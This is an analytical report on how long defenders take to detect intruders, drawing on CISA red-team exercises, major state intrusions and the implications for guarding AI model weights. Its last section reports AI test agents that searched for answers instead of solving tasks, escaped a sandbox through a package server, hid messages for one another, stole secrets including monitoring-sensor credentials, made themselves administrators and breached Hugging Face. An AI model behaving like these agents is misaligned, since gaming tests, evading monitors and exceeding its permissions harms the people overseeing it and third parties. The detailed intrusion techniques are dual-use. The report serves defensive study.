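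The tests can follow those reports closely. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) found that much of one Mustang Panda scenario appeared to come directly from a report by Trend Micro, one of the vendors under test. A good score therefore shows that a vendor has built working alarms from published knowledge. That is useful because many attackers reuse old methods, but it doesn't measure how often the vendor would detect a state attacker using new ones.

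A perfect score can be a bad sign. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* points out that many attack techniques are also used in legitimate work, so a product that raises an alarm for every one may produce too many false alarms. A sensible vendor might record some techniques without raising an alarm, and score lower as a result.

### Five months inside a federal agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks, runs red-team exercises that test staff as well as software. In July 2024, CISA published an account of a 2023 exercise against a large federal civilian agency. It was a SILENTSHIELD exercise, CISA's name for a long, unannounced simulation of an attack by a nation-state. The exercise lasted about eight months, and the red team spent the last three working with the defenders.

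The red team entered one part of the network through a web server that the agency hadn't patched, and the main office network through a phishing email. It found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the accounts on the list had powerful rights and passwords more than eight years old. The team then took control of the whole office network, reached the agency's most sensitive servers and entered a partner organisation's network.

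After five months, the team told the agency's security operations centre (SOC), the group responsible for finding intruders, what it had been doing. The SOC hadn't asked CISA about any suspicious activity and didn't appear to be investigating. Five months is therefore a minimum for the time to detection, because the team revealed itself before the SOC detected it. Late in the first phase, the team had even switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to try to attract attention.

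CISA wrote in its summary that the team remained undetected throughout this phase, but endpoint sensors had detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the file from the first phishing attack. The defenders did not always read those alerts as part of their daily routine, and the agency kept quarantined files for only 30 days.

System administrators also noticed strange network behaviour and spent weeks investigating it, but they worked separately from the SOC, which never heard about the investigation. The red team saw the administrators searching the machines it controlled and moved its tools in response. The agency's forensic staff wrote a report on the first break-in, but it left out the administrators' investigation and didn't trace the intruders beyond the vulnerable servers.

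Soon after breaking in, the red team told its trusted contacts at the agency about the unpatched server. The agency took more than two weeks to patch it and never examined the affected servers thoroughly. CISA believes that a thorough examination would have revealed the intrusion.

A fault in one of the team's tools caused 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring didn't treat it as abnormal. At 8 GB a day, an intruder could copy 1 TB of model weights in 125 days, which is less than the five months that the team went unnoticed. The agency might well have noticed such a surge if it had happened every day, but a developer would be unwise to count on that.

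Missing records made it harder to find out what had happened. The agency kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days, so those from at least the first two months were probably gone by the time CISA came forward. Other records were in long-term storage, where nobody analysed them. The defenders also didn't monitor the network's look-ups of internet addresses, which can carry hidden messages, because they believed their parent organisation was doing it.

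### What changed once the defenders knew

In the final three months, the red team met the agency's senior technical staff every week. It didn't tell them which machines it had compromised or what its files were called, so the staff had to develop their own ways of finding both.

The defenders' first attempts show the limits of looking for known threats. After identifying one of the team's tools, they wrote a rule to recognise it. The rule found several similar files but none from the other six families of software the team was using to control machines. CISA explains that the defenders were used to catching the agency's own red teams, which relied on particular methods, and that a new attacker avoided nearly all their alarms. MITRE's tests can't measure this weakness because they use well-known attackers.

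The defenders then wrote rules to detect behaviour that different tools share. For instance, an intruder may install a background service so that their program survives a restart. The old rule detected one command that creates services, whereas a better rule detects the new service however it was created. Staff also began to review endpoint alerts promptly, which helped the SOC identify new attempts to move between machines. CISA reports measurable improvements in response times but doesn't publish the measurements.

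The agency also removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts and introduced checks on servers that contact the internet unexpectedly. It had to combine records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins to understand the full extent of the intrusion.

These results are encouraging, but the defenders achieved them after CISA had told them an intruder was inside, so they no longer had to decide whether an odd event justified a week of investigation. The exercise shows that the agency's staff could learn to find a skilled intruder, but not whether they would have started looking for the next one without being told.

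CISA's main advice is to define normal activity and investigate everything else, because lists of known threats mostly produce an unmanageable amount of noise. Normal activity is easier to define on a single-purpose server than on a researcher's laptop. Keeping a list of approved checkpoint copies and investigating any others applies the same principle.

### Making noise on purpose

After reaching its goals, a red team can deliberately make its activity more conspicuous to find out what it takes for defenders to respond. A CISA team did this in 2022 at a large critical infrastructure operator whose security CISA (2023) described as mature. The defenders noticed nothing at any stage. However, an additional login check kept the team out of one of the most sensitive systems, so the organisation's preventive measures worked better than its monitoring.

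Defenders at another infrastructure operator did better, but only after a warning. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a roughly three-month exercise in which the attacking team got in through a back door that an earlier security test had left on a web server. CISA considered the back door so dangerous that it officially notified the organisation. The defenders started searching and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the team from all but four of the machines it controlled.

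The defenders succeeded with fairly ordinary methods. They analysed network flow records and noticed that someone was using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. This supports the laboratory findings that logins and network flows can reveal an intruder. But the defenders largely missed the team's activity on their Windows machines, and the team remained undetected for months in an older part of the network that had no endpoint sensors.

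The organisation could also have discovered the attack earlier. Its sensor blocked the team's first phishing attempt and raised an alert, but nobody read it.

In the second phase, the team staged 13 events that it meant the defenders to notice. The table gives six of them.

| What the team did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ran a well-known malicious file on a server that controls logins | The endpoint sensor removed it |
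| Created accounts with control over the whole office network | No alarm, because the relevant alert was off; it worked once staff turned it on |
| Used a powerful administrator's account to run programs on many machines | No reaction that the team could identify |
| Connected a server that controls logins directly to an outside machine | No reaction that the team could identify |
| Sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data out of the network | A proxy, which relays traffic to the internet, probably blocked the first attempt; a second attempt in smaller pieces succeeded, and staff cut off the machine hours later |
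| Ran simulated ransomware on users' computers | Two of nine users reported it, and staff then identified every affected machine |

The team couldn't see everything the defenders did, so some reactions may be missing from the table. The alert that was off still shows a limit of product tests. The software could detect the new accounts and would have scored well in a laboratory, but in the working organisation it detected nothing until the red team's test exposed the problem.

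The 1 GB transfer is the closest of these events to a theft of weights. The automatic block worked immediately but covered only one way of sending the data. People responded hours after the data had left, which would be fast enough only against a theft that takes days.

### The same attack on two security teams

In an advisory of August 2026, CISA described simultaneous exercises in which its red team used similar methods against two organisations. This comparison, CISA's most recent, separates the defenders' skill from the attackers' better than the earlier exercises do. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) gives a detailed account. Organisation A provided government services. Organisation B was a water utility (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026), and its defenders did much better.

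At Organisation A, the team took over the office network and reached all the sensitive systems on its list. It then read the SOC's emails and recorded analysts' keystrokes to check whether they had noticed. No one had recognised the attack, although eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the organisation had received alerts.

Paganini explains that the real alerts got lost among the thousands of false alarms the SOC was receiving, many of which the software rated as more serious. Analysts eventually looked at some alerts from the attack, which concerned a system for managing the organisation's computers. They couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did, so they marked the alerts as false. The organisation had several SOCs with different endpoint sensors, and none could see what the others saw. It also had no written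 procedure for passing on a doubtful case, so analysts tended to wait.

Axelsson described this problem of rare attacks and frequent false alarms in 1999, but his calculation assumes that an analyst who checks an alarm will find out whether it is true. At Organisation A, analysts examined true alarms and rejected them because they didn't know their own systems well enough. Analysts at an AI developer could make the same mistake if they don't know which training jobs normally read a checkpoint.

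At Organisation B, staff noticed the first attempts to break in, isolated the affected machines within minutes and reinstalled their software before returning them to users. Aviatrix, a security vendor, puts the containment time at 2 to 20 minutes. Even this team might be too slow to stop a copy that takes 13 minutes, but it was responding to the break-in, before the attackers had found anything worth stealing.

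The quick response forced the red team to continue from an assumed breach, in which the attackers start with access inside the network. From there, they found a password in a readable file, took control of Organisation B's office network as well, and gained access to every employee's email. The defenders detected some of the later activity in the cloud, but only after the attackers had got in. A real intruder would have had to find another way into the network, which a patient state group might manage. The exercise shows that a team can be very good at noticing break-ins and still miss much of what follows.

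### How far the results apply to AI developers

Only one of the five organisations in these exercises recognised the intrusion promptly without help. The five were not a random sample, because some had asked for the exercise and CISA selects cases to publish for the lessons they offer. Even if they had been, the true proportion could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent.

CISA's results could overstate or understate how easily an AI developer would detect a state attacker. CISA's teams relied heavily on known flaws and forgotten passwords, so a group with unpublished exploits might be harder to notice. A wealthy AI developer may have more capable defenders than a water utility, and perhaps fewer forgotten machines. But its systems change faster, so it is harder for analysts to know what is normal.

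The attackers in these exercises were also people. AI agents could try many more routes at once, which might set off more alarms but would give defenders less time to read them. There is too little public data on how often security teams notice such agents on monitored networks to tell which effect is stronger.

No AI developer appears to have published a comparable account of its own red-team exercises, with detection times and missed alarms, although some have promised to run such tests. A developer could stage the theft of a dummy checkpoint as large as the real one, without telling the SOC. It could then publish how long it took for the first alarm to sound and for somebody to recognise the theft, and how much of the file had left before the transfer stopped.

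## State intrusions that were eventually found: how long they lasted and what gave them away

The federal agency in CISA's eight-month exercise learned of the intrusion from the red team. State attackers don't tell their victims, so our knowledge of how long they stay hidden comes from investigations that begin after someone notices something wrong.

### Two weeks for the typical victim, four months for spying

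The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and reports a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outside organisations told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14 per cent.

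Attackers who tell their victims about an intrusion usually want money. In ransomware cases, where a gang locks a company's files and demands payment, the gang was the first to tell the victim 44 per cent of the time. These cases can lower the median dwell time even if defenders are no better at detection, because the intruder decides when to reveal the intrusion. A group that copies model weights for a government has no such reason to tell the victim.

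Espionage intrusions alone went undetected for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start with a genuine login. Under the race formula, a defender with a median detection time of 122 days has a 5.5 per cent chance of catching a ten-day theft before it is complete.

The median could have risen from 11 to 14 days because the mix of intruders changed, even if defenders found each kind as fast as before. Espionage groups doubled from 8 to 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed, and groups seeking money fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says the rise likely reflects attackers' growing skill at evasion, while the report itself points to the number of espionage and North Korean cases.

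The sample also covers only one firm's investigations, so it leaves out companies that handle their own incidents or hire another firm. High-tech companies were the most frequent targets, at 17 per cent, but that category is much wider than AI development.

Two campaigns that investigators link to China lasted far longer than the typical case. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that intrusions using the BRICKSTORM back door went unnoticed for 393 days on average. A group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory by CISA and other American and allied agencies.

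| Intrusions | Time hidden | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations in 2025 | 14 days | Median |
| Espionage cases among them | 122 days | Median |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days | Mean |
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | At least 5 years | Minimum for the longest known cases |

These figures aren't directly comparable. For example, if five intrusions last 30, 60, 100, 200 and 1,575 days, their mean is 393 days but their median is only 100. The typical BRICKSTORM victim may therefore have found the intruder much sooner than the reported mean suggests.

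### Why the real times are probably longer

Leaving out undiscovered intrusions can make the median time to discovery much shorter. Suppose spies break into 100 companies and only 60 ever find out, after a median of 122 days. By day 122, only 30 of the 100 have discovered the intrusion. The median for all 100 is the day the 50th finds out, which could be years later. If more than half never find out, there is no median for the whole group.

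Short log retention causes a different error by making intrusions look shorter than they were. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days and an intruder entered 400 days ago, the earliest surviving trace may be only 90 days old. Counting from that trace gives less than a quarter of the true dwell time. Leaving out cases with unknown start dates also lowers the average, because the longest intrusions are the most likely to outlast the logs. Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases the evidence of the first break-in had already expired.

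A campaign's average dwell time can also rise after investigators publish it. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports Google's expectation that companies may keep finding traces of BRICKSTORM for at least two more years. An intruder who had been inside for 393 days at the time of Google's warning and was found two years later would have a dwell time of 1,123 days.

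Other errors can make state intrusions seem longer than they typically are. When Google publishes the signs of a campaign, many companies search their networks at about the same time. A search on any one day is more likely to find an intrusion that lasts two years than one that lasts a week, so these searches find a disproportionate share of long intrusions. BRICKSTORM and Volt Typhoon also became well known partly because they were so hard to detect, so they aren't a fair sample of state intrusions, though they do show what capable groups can achieve.

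### BRICKSTORM: machines that nobody was monitoring

Google attributes the BRICKSTORM intrusions to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups. The victims included law firms, technology companies and online software providers. Yoder and colleagues think the groups wanted more than the victims' own secrets, since access to such companies can also help attackers enter customers' networks and develop new exploits.

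The intruders put the back door on appliances, which are special-purpose devices such as firewalls, remote-access gateways and the systems that manage virtual machines. Endpoint sensors don't run on most of these devices. Companies often leave them out of their central logs and may not have a complete list of them. Investigators often couldn't establish how the intruders got in, but in at least one case it was through a zero-day vulnerability.

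From there the intruders generally used valid passwords. The back door probably captured some of them as they passed through the appliance. On one management server, they also installed a program that could collect passwords from the login page. They loaded it directly into the server's memory, which avoided the usual change to a configuration file and the restart that might have drawn attention.

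The intruders' technique of cloning virtual machines could be adapted to steal weights. Many companies run several virtual machines on one physical computer, and an administrator can clone a virtual machine with a single command. The intruders cloned machines that held passwords, then read the files from the clone's disk without switching it on. The original machine probably had a sensor, but the clone's copy never ran. In one logged case, an intruder ordered a clone at 3:37 a.m., had it within five minutes and deleted it 28 minutes after he began.

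The management server had recorded every step. An alert on any cloning of a login server would have caught this theft. It would probably have raised few false alarms, because administrators rarely need to clone those servers. An AI developer could apply the same rule to snapshots of any disk that holds a checkpoint.

In several cases the intruders logged in to the victim's internal code store with valid credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files, as an engineer might. At one company that had already begun responding to the intrusion, they installed a new copy of the back door with a timer that kept it inactive until a date months ahead. A company that searched only for suspicious connections would have found nothing and might have declared its network clean.

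Google saw no network address or copy of the malicious program reused at a second victim, so lists of known addresses or files were little help. Rules that recognised patterns inside the program worked better. Several companies found it by running such rules over their backups, which in some cases held the only remaining copy because the intruders had removed the program from the live machine.

Defenders can also look for unusual connections from appliances. An appliance's management address should contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker, and appliances rarely need to log in to office computers. A company can investigate every exception if it has a complete list of its appliances.

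The Hacker News (2026) describes a later case, which the security company Volexity uncovered in September 2025. The intruders had put BRICKSTORM on a file-storage appliance and reached it through the victim's remote-access service, so their connections came from addresses in the victim's normal range. They had exploited a flaw that the appliance's maker didn't fix until March 2026. A second-hand account, VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*, says that unusual traffic from the appliance exposed them after at least 18 months. The intruders later returned and installed a different back door on another storage device.

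The known extent of the campaign has grown since Google's first report. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the attacks affected dozens of organisations and began at least three years before the article, and that officials still had only a limited view of the campaign.

### Volt Typhoon: five years of behaving like an administrator

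Volt Typhoon has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies believe its main purpose is to prepare to disrupt these organisations in a crisis, rather than to steal information. It usually enters through a flaw in a firewall or similar device, then connects through the victim's remote-access service with stolen administrator passwords.

The group rarely installs malicious software after that. It uses programs already on the machines so that its activity looks like an administrator's. Security specialists call this living off the land. CISA also says that in some cases the group may have used stolen passwords only during working hours, to avoid triggering alarms about unusual logins. It copied records of successful logins from the victims' logs to learn what normal activity looked like, and deleted selected log entries that could reveal its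 presence.

Volt Typhoon went back for new passwords because the ones it had stolen would eventually have expired. At one victim, the group probably copied the central database of accounts and hashed passwords from three login servers over four years. At another, it took the database twice in nine months. Each theft was another chance to detect the group, because the system normally keeps the database file locked and the group had to make a snapshot of a login server's disk to copy it.

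The five-year figure may not apply directly to an AI developer, because some victims were small organisations with limited security and the group did very little between password thefts. An intruder who wants weights must eventually move large files, but could maintain access just as quietly for years and copy the weights only when a valuable model was ready. Most of the intrusion would then pass before there was a large transfer to notice.

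### Storm-0558: the alarm that one victim had built

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into email accounts at 22 organisations, as well as 503 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, describes the intrusion in unusual detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. It reports that several sources link the group to China.

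When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass that the mail servers accept as proof of identity, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made the mail servers accept it for organisations' accounts too. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it had been replacing such keys by hand and stopped after a major outage linked to the process. It also had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

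The US State Department noticed first. Its security team saw odd access on 15 June and, the next day, several alerts from Big Yellow Taxi, a rule it had written for a log that records access to items in a mailbox. The team had used this log to list the applications that normally opened the department's mail, so that it could flag unfamiliar ones. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) describes the same comparison with normal activity.

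The State Department's team could easily have dismissed the alerts, because the activity could have been normal, the rule had produced false alarms before, and the team rated the event as only moderately serious. But it called Microsoft the same day, a Friday, worked through a holiday weekend, and had confirmed the intrusion by Monday. Its analysts knew their system well and had three years of experience of unusual access to mailboxes, unlike the analysts at Organisation A in CISA's exercises.

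Few, if any, of the other victims could have done the same, because Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence. Few of the organisations that had it examined it in detail. CISA later reproduced the group's method of taking email and concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided creating these records. Any victim that had the log and a good rule for reading it could therefore have detected Storm-0558.

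Microsoft took longer to understand what had happened. It first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over users' devices. Following the company's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from victims, which proved useless. Microsoft didn't discover that somebody was forging tokens until 26 June. The board's dates are slightly inconsistent, since it also says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. By 27 June the company had cleared the remaining credentials derived from the key. The response therefore took between eight and eleven days from the department's call.

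After Microsoft invalidated the key, its own system no longer used it, so any new attempt to use it had to come from an intruder. Storm-0558 tried the key, which helped Microsoft trace the group's activity. The group almost immediately began phishing to regain access to the mailboxes it had lost.

The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft dated the start to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs later put the first access on 6 June. Neither Commerce nor the British victims could check the earlier period properly, because they hadn't bought the licence and Microsoft had never collected the records.

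Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including one in which a quantum computer broke its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It had found no dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence. If the group took the key in 2021, the theft went unnoticed for about two years, and the six weeks cover only the part of the operation that was discovered. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the theft of a checkpoint's encryption key, because the key is too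 small to show up in the volume of outgoing data.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have detected the forgeries itself by looking for tokens that its system wouldn't have produced. It also found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. Chance also helped the investigation. Microsoft believes an earlier disruption had forced the group onto servers that were easier to identify than its usual ones.

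Even direct warnings didn't always work, because some victims took Microsoft's notifications for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, though he changed it anyway without using the link. Such doubts matter because about a third of the victims in Mandiant's figures first heard about the intrusion from an outsider.

### NXP: chip designs and an airline

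The theft of chip designs from NXP, a Dutch semiconductor company, is closer to a theft of weights because the intruders were after valuable technical files. NXP has said little about it, and most public information comes from the Dutch newspaper NRC. In November 2023, NRC reported that Chimera, a group researchers link to China, had been inside the company's network from late 2017 until early 2020.

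The group started with employees' account details from earlier leaks at other websites and then guessed passwords. It got past the second login check by changing the phone numbers attached to accounts. Every few weeks it returned to look for new material, which it packed into encrypted archives and sent out through ordinary cloud storage services.

NXP discovered the group through an investigation at Transavia, a Dutch airline, rather than through its own alarms. The same hackers had broken into Transavia, and investigators there found communication with NXP's network addresses.

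NXP hasn't disclosed which designs the group took. It said the theft caused no material damage because the data was too complex to use easily for copying its products. A complete checkpoint would be much easier to use.

A patient thief also has little need for a large transfer. If the group returned every three weeks for 27 months, it made about 39 visits, enough to remove a 1 TB model at 26 GB a visit. The number and size of these visits are only illustrative, but the real group's habit of returning for new files would suit a thief who also wanted each new checkpoint.

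### SolarWinds: a second phone

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside SolarWinds by September 2019. They hid a back door in Orion updates, which customers began installing in March 2020. As many as 18,000 customers received the back door. The hackers broke further into the networks of a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

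The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers' computers accepted them. The back door then waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, which made it harder to connect the first suspicious message with the update. Its messages also resembled Orion's usual traffic.

FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, exposed the operation in December 2020. Its staff noticed a second phone registered for login checks on an employee's account and asked the employee, who hadn't registered it. The investigation led to Orion, and FireEye found the back door by taking the program apart. By then the hackers had stolen the tools FireEye's red teams used to test customers' defences. About 15 months had passed since the earliest date SolarWinds initially gave for the break-in, and nearly nine since the first infected updates.

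Others had seen parts of the same operation. In the spring of 2020, the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion. Wired reported in 2023 that the department had brought in Mandiant and contacted SolarWinds, but nobody found the back door. In July 2020, Volexity suspected Orion while investigating an intrusion at a think tank but couldn't prove it. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, blocked an attack on its own Orion server that autumn but didn't uncover the wider campaign.

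These organisations had done better than the many customers who noticed nothing, but each saw only its own network, where one Orion server behaving strangely could have a local explanation. Three such servers at unrelated organisations would have pointed to SolarWinds if anyone had combined the reports. SolarWinds never established for certain how the hackers first got into its network.

### What hid the intruders, and what exposed them

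The intruders in all of these cases hid by using valid credentials, although Storm-0558 forged its own. A stolen password, a forged token and an update with a genuine signature all pass the checks that control access.

Records were missing for several reasons, and each needs its own remedy. Commerce hadn't bought the log it needed. Many BRICKSTORM victims' logs expired too soon. Ninety days of records cover less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. Keeping logs longer wouldn't have helped where an appliance never sent any, or where Volt Typhoon had deleted them. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to a central store that keeps them after the machine is gone, and raising an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

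The successful alarms were narrow. The State Department monitored which applications opened mailboxes. FireEye noticed a new phone on an employee's account and asked the employee about it, which took far less effort than a forensic investigation. An AI developer could do the same when a new device appears on an account that can read checkpoints.

The volume of outgoing data played no known part in exposing Storm-0558, NXP's intruders or the SolarWinds hackers, so these cases provide no evidence that monitoring volume catches state groups. Monitoring it could still help protect model weights, which take up far more space than 60,000 emails.

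An AI developer might also not have another victim to alert it, as these organisations did. The State Department's alarm exposed an attack on 21 other organisations, an airline's investigation led to the discovery of the intrusion at NXP, and FireEye's discovery alerted thousands of Orion customers. Each group of attackers had used the same methods or servers against many targets, so detection by one victim helped expose the attacks on others. A state that wanted one company's weights could build an operation for that company alone, and there would be no other victim to detect it.

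## The compromise of OpenAI's research cluster and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. These agents, which are models that run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one, had escaped from OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI had been testing them but didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July.

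OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the time of most events to the minute. No government took part, and the report mentions no theft of model weights. It is still probably the most detailed public record of how long a frontier developer took to notice and stop intruders in its own research systems.

The record of those delays comes mainly from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings and allowed three outside researchers onto its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' behaviour rather than the security staff's response.

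The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal package server that supplied approved software. They used this server to look for the test's answers instead of solving the tasks.

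### Three warnings before the breach

In May, agents working on other tasks began leaving notes for one another on the package server. By 26 May they had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and also noticed unauthorised internet access. The report describes no follow-up action.

Misuse that nobody stopped in May helped to teach a later model the same habit, a problem that an ordinary company wouldn't face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, and that model could read the notes its predecessors had left. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels like these notes.

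At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. On 27 June, less than 28 hours later, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about port scanning, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop.

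That advice is easier to understand given that a hacking test is expected to produce port scanning, so the alarm seemed to have an innocent explanation. The responders had accurate information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The agents kept control for another week, until their activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. An alarm on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised account and to changes that only an administrator could have made. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

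Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. The three warnings had come 46, 14 and 6 days earlier. On 13 July agents also took over the rebuilt package server, and OpenAI's report lists no alarm about that until 19 July.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The final alarm concerned unusual calls to the identity and permission management systems, made through the package server's roles. By then a different unreleased model was also involved. Its agents had found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Much of the worst damage inside OpenAI came after this alarm.

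| Time (UTC) | Time since alarm | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | The monitoring tool raises the alarm |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal access tokens; they read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs the package server |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates a new administrator account |
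| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve the task that the test had set |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The alarm came early enough for responders to prevent the theft of the 956 secrets, but they didn't halt the runs within the necessary two and a half hours. The sensor credentials are especially worrying because an intruder who can interfere with the sensors may disable many later alarms at once. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the secrets would have given access to stored model weights.

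During the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of these credentials because an intruder in its own systems had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

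Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Outside warnings had exposed several of the state intrusions, but here OpenAI, which had developed the attackers, connected them to the intrusion only after its own alarm, four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

The delays from each signal are below. "Takeover" means the agents' control of the package server, which began a month after the first signal.

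| Signal | Until staff recognised a takeover | Until they began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate): a team sees disallowed internet access | 40 days | 54 days |
| 27 June: port-scanning alarm | 8 days | 22 days |
| 5 July: alarm after the outage | Same day | 14 days, including a pause of about two days |
| 19 July: alarm about identity calls | At most 5 h 34 min | 5 h 34 min |

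Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family by 23 July, and says it stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had identified after the main shutdown. RAND's warning about forgotten checkpoints concerned thieves, but such checkpoints are also a problem for an incident team that needs to find every copy quickly.

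### How Hugging Face noticed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, and the connection between several of these signals revealed the compromise. Researchers have so far reported mainly benchmark results for this kind of triage.

A later account makes the success look more limited. On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that the IT company noze summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals during the attack, but the system didn't raise their severity as it should have, and nobody connected them while it was under way.

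These accounts are hard to reconcile completely. The triage may have connected the signals late, or it may have connected them in time but rated the result too low to alert a responder. Hugging Face's remedy fits the second explanation. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

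The disclosure, published on a Thursday, doesn't give the time of the first alarm. It says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. If so, the company detected it between 43 and 58 hours after the first secrets leaked on Saturday morning. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, so the agents were inside for about two and a half days.

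Blocking individual routes had not been enough. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the intruder switching routes and rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed one. Cutting the network worked because defenders didn't need to know every route.

### Thousands of actions and a model that refused

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on 11 July. According to noze, they had full control of a machine by 19:53, less than four hours later. OpenAI says the agents went from a single small process to administrator rights across several clusters in under 13 hours. One shared account mistakenly had far more permissions than it needed, which helped them.

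Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a replay of the incident, counts 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. noze reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds. At one minute per action, an analyst would need 128 hours, or 16 eight-hour shifts, to review that day's actions.

The total doesn't measure how much Hugging Face's sensors recorded. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that they rebuilt the actions from the agents' logs, which were on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The first two days of activity also came before the breach. A careful state group would be unlikely to leave investigators such complete logs.

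Investigators first tried to analyse the material with commercial models from leading AI companies. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. The filters could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from someone preparing one. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

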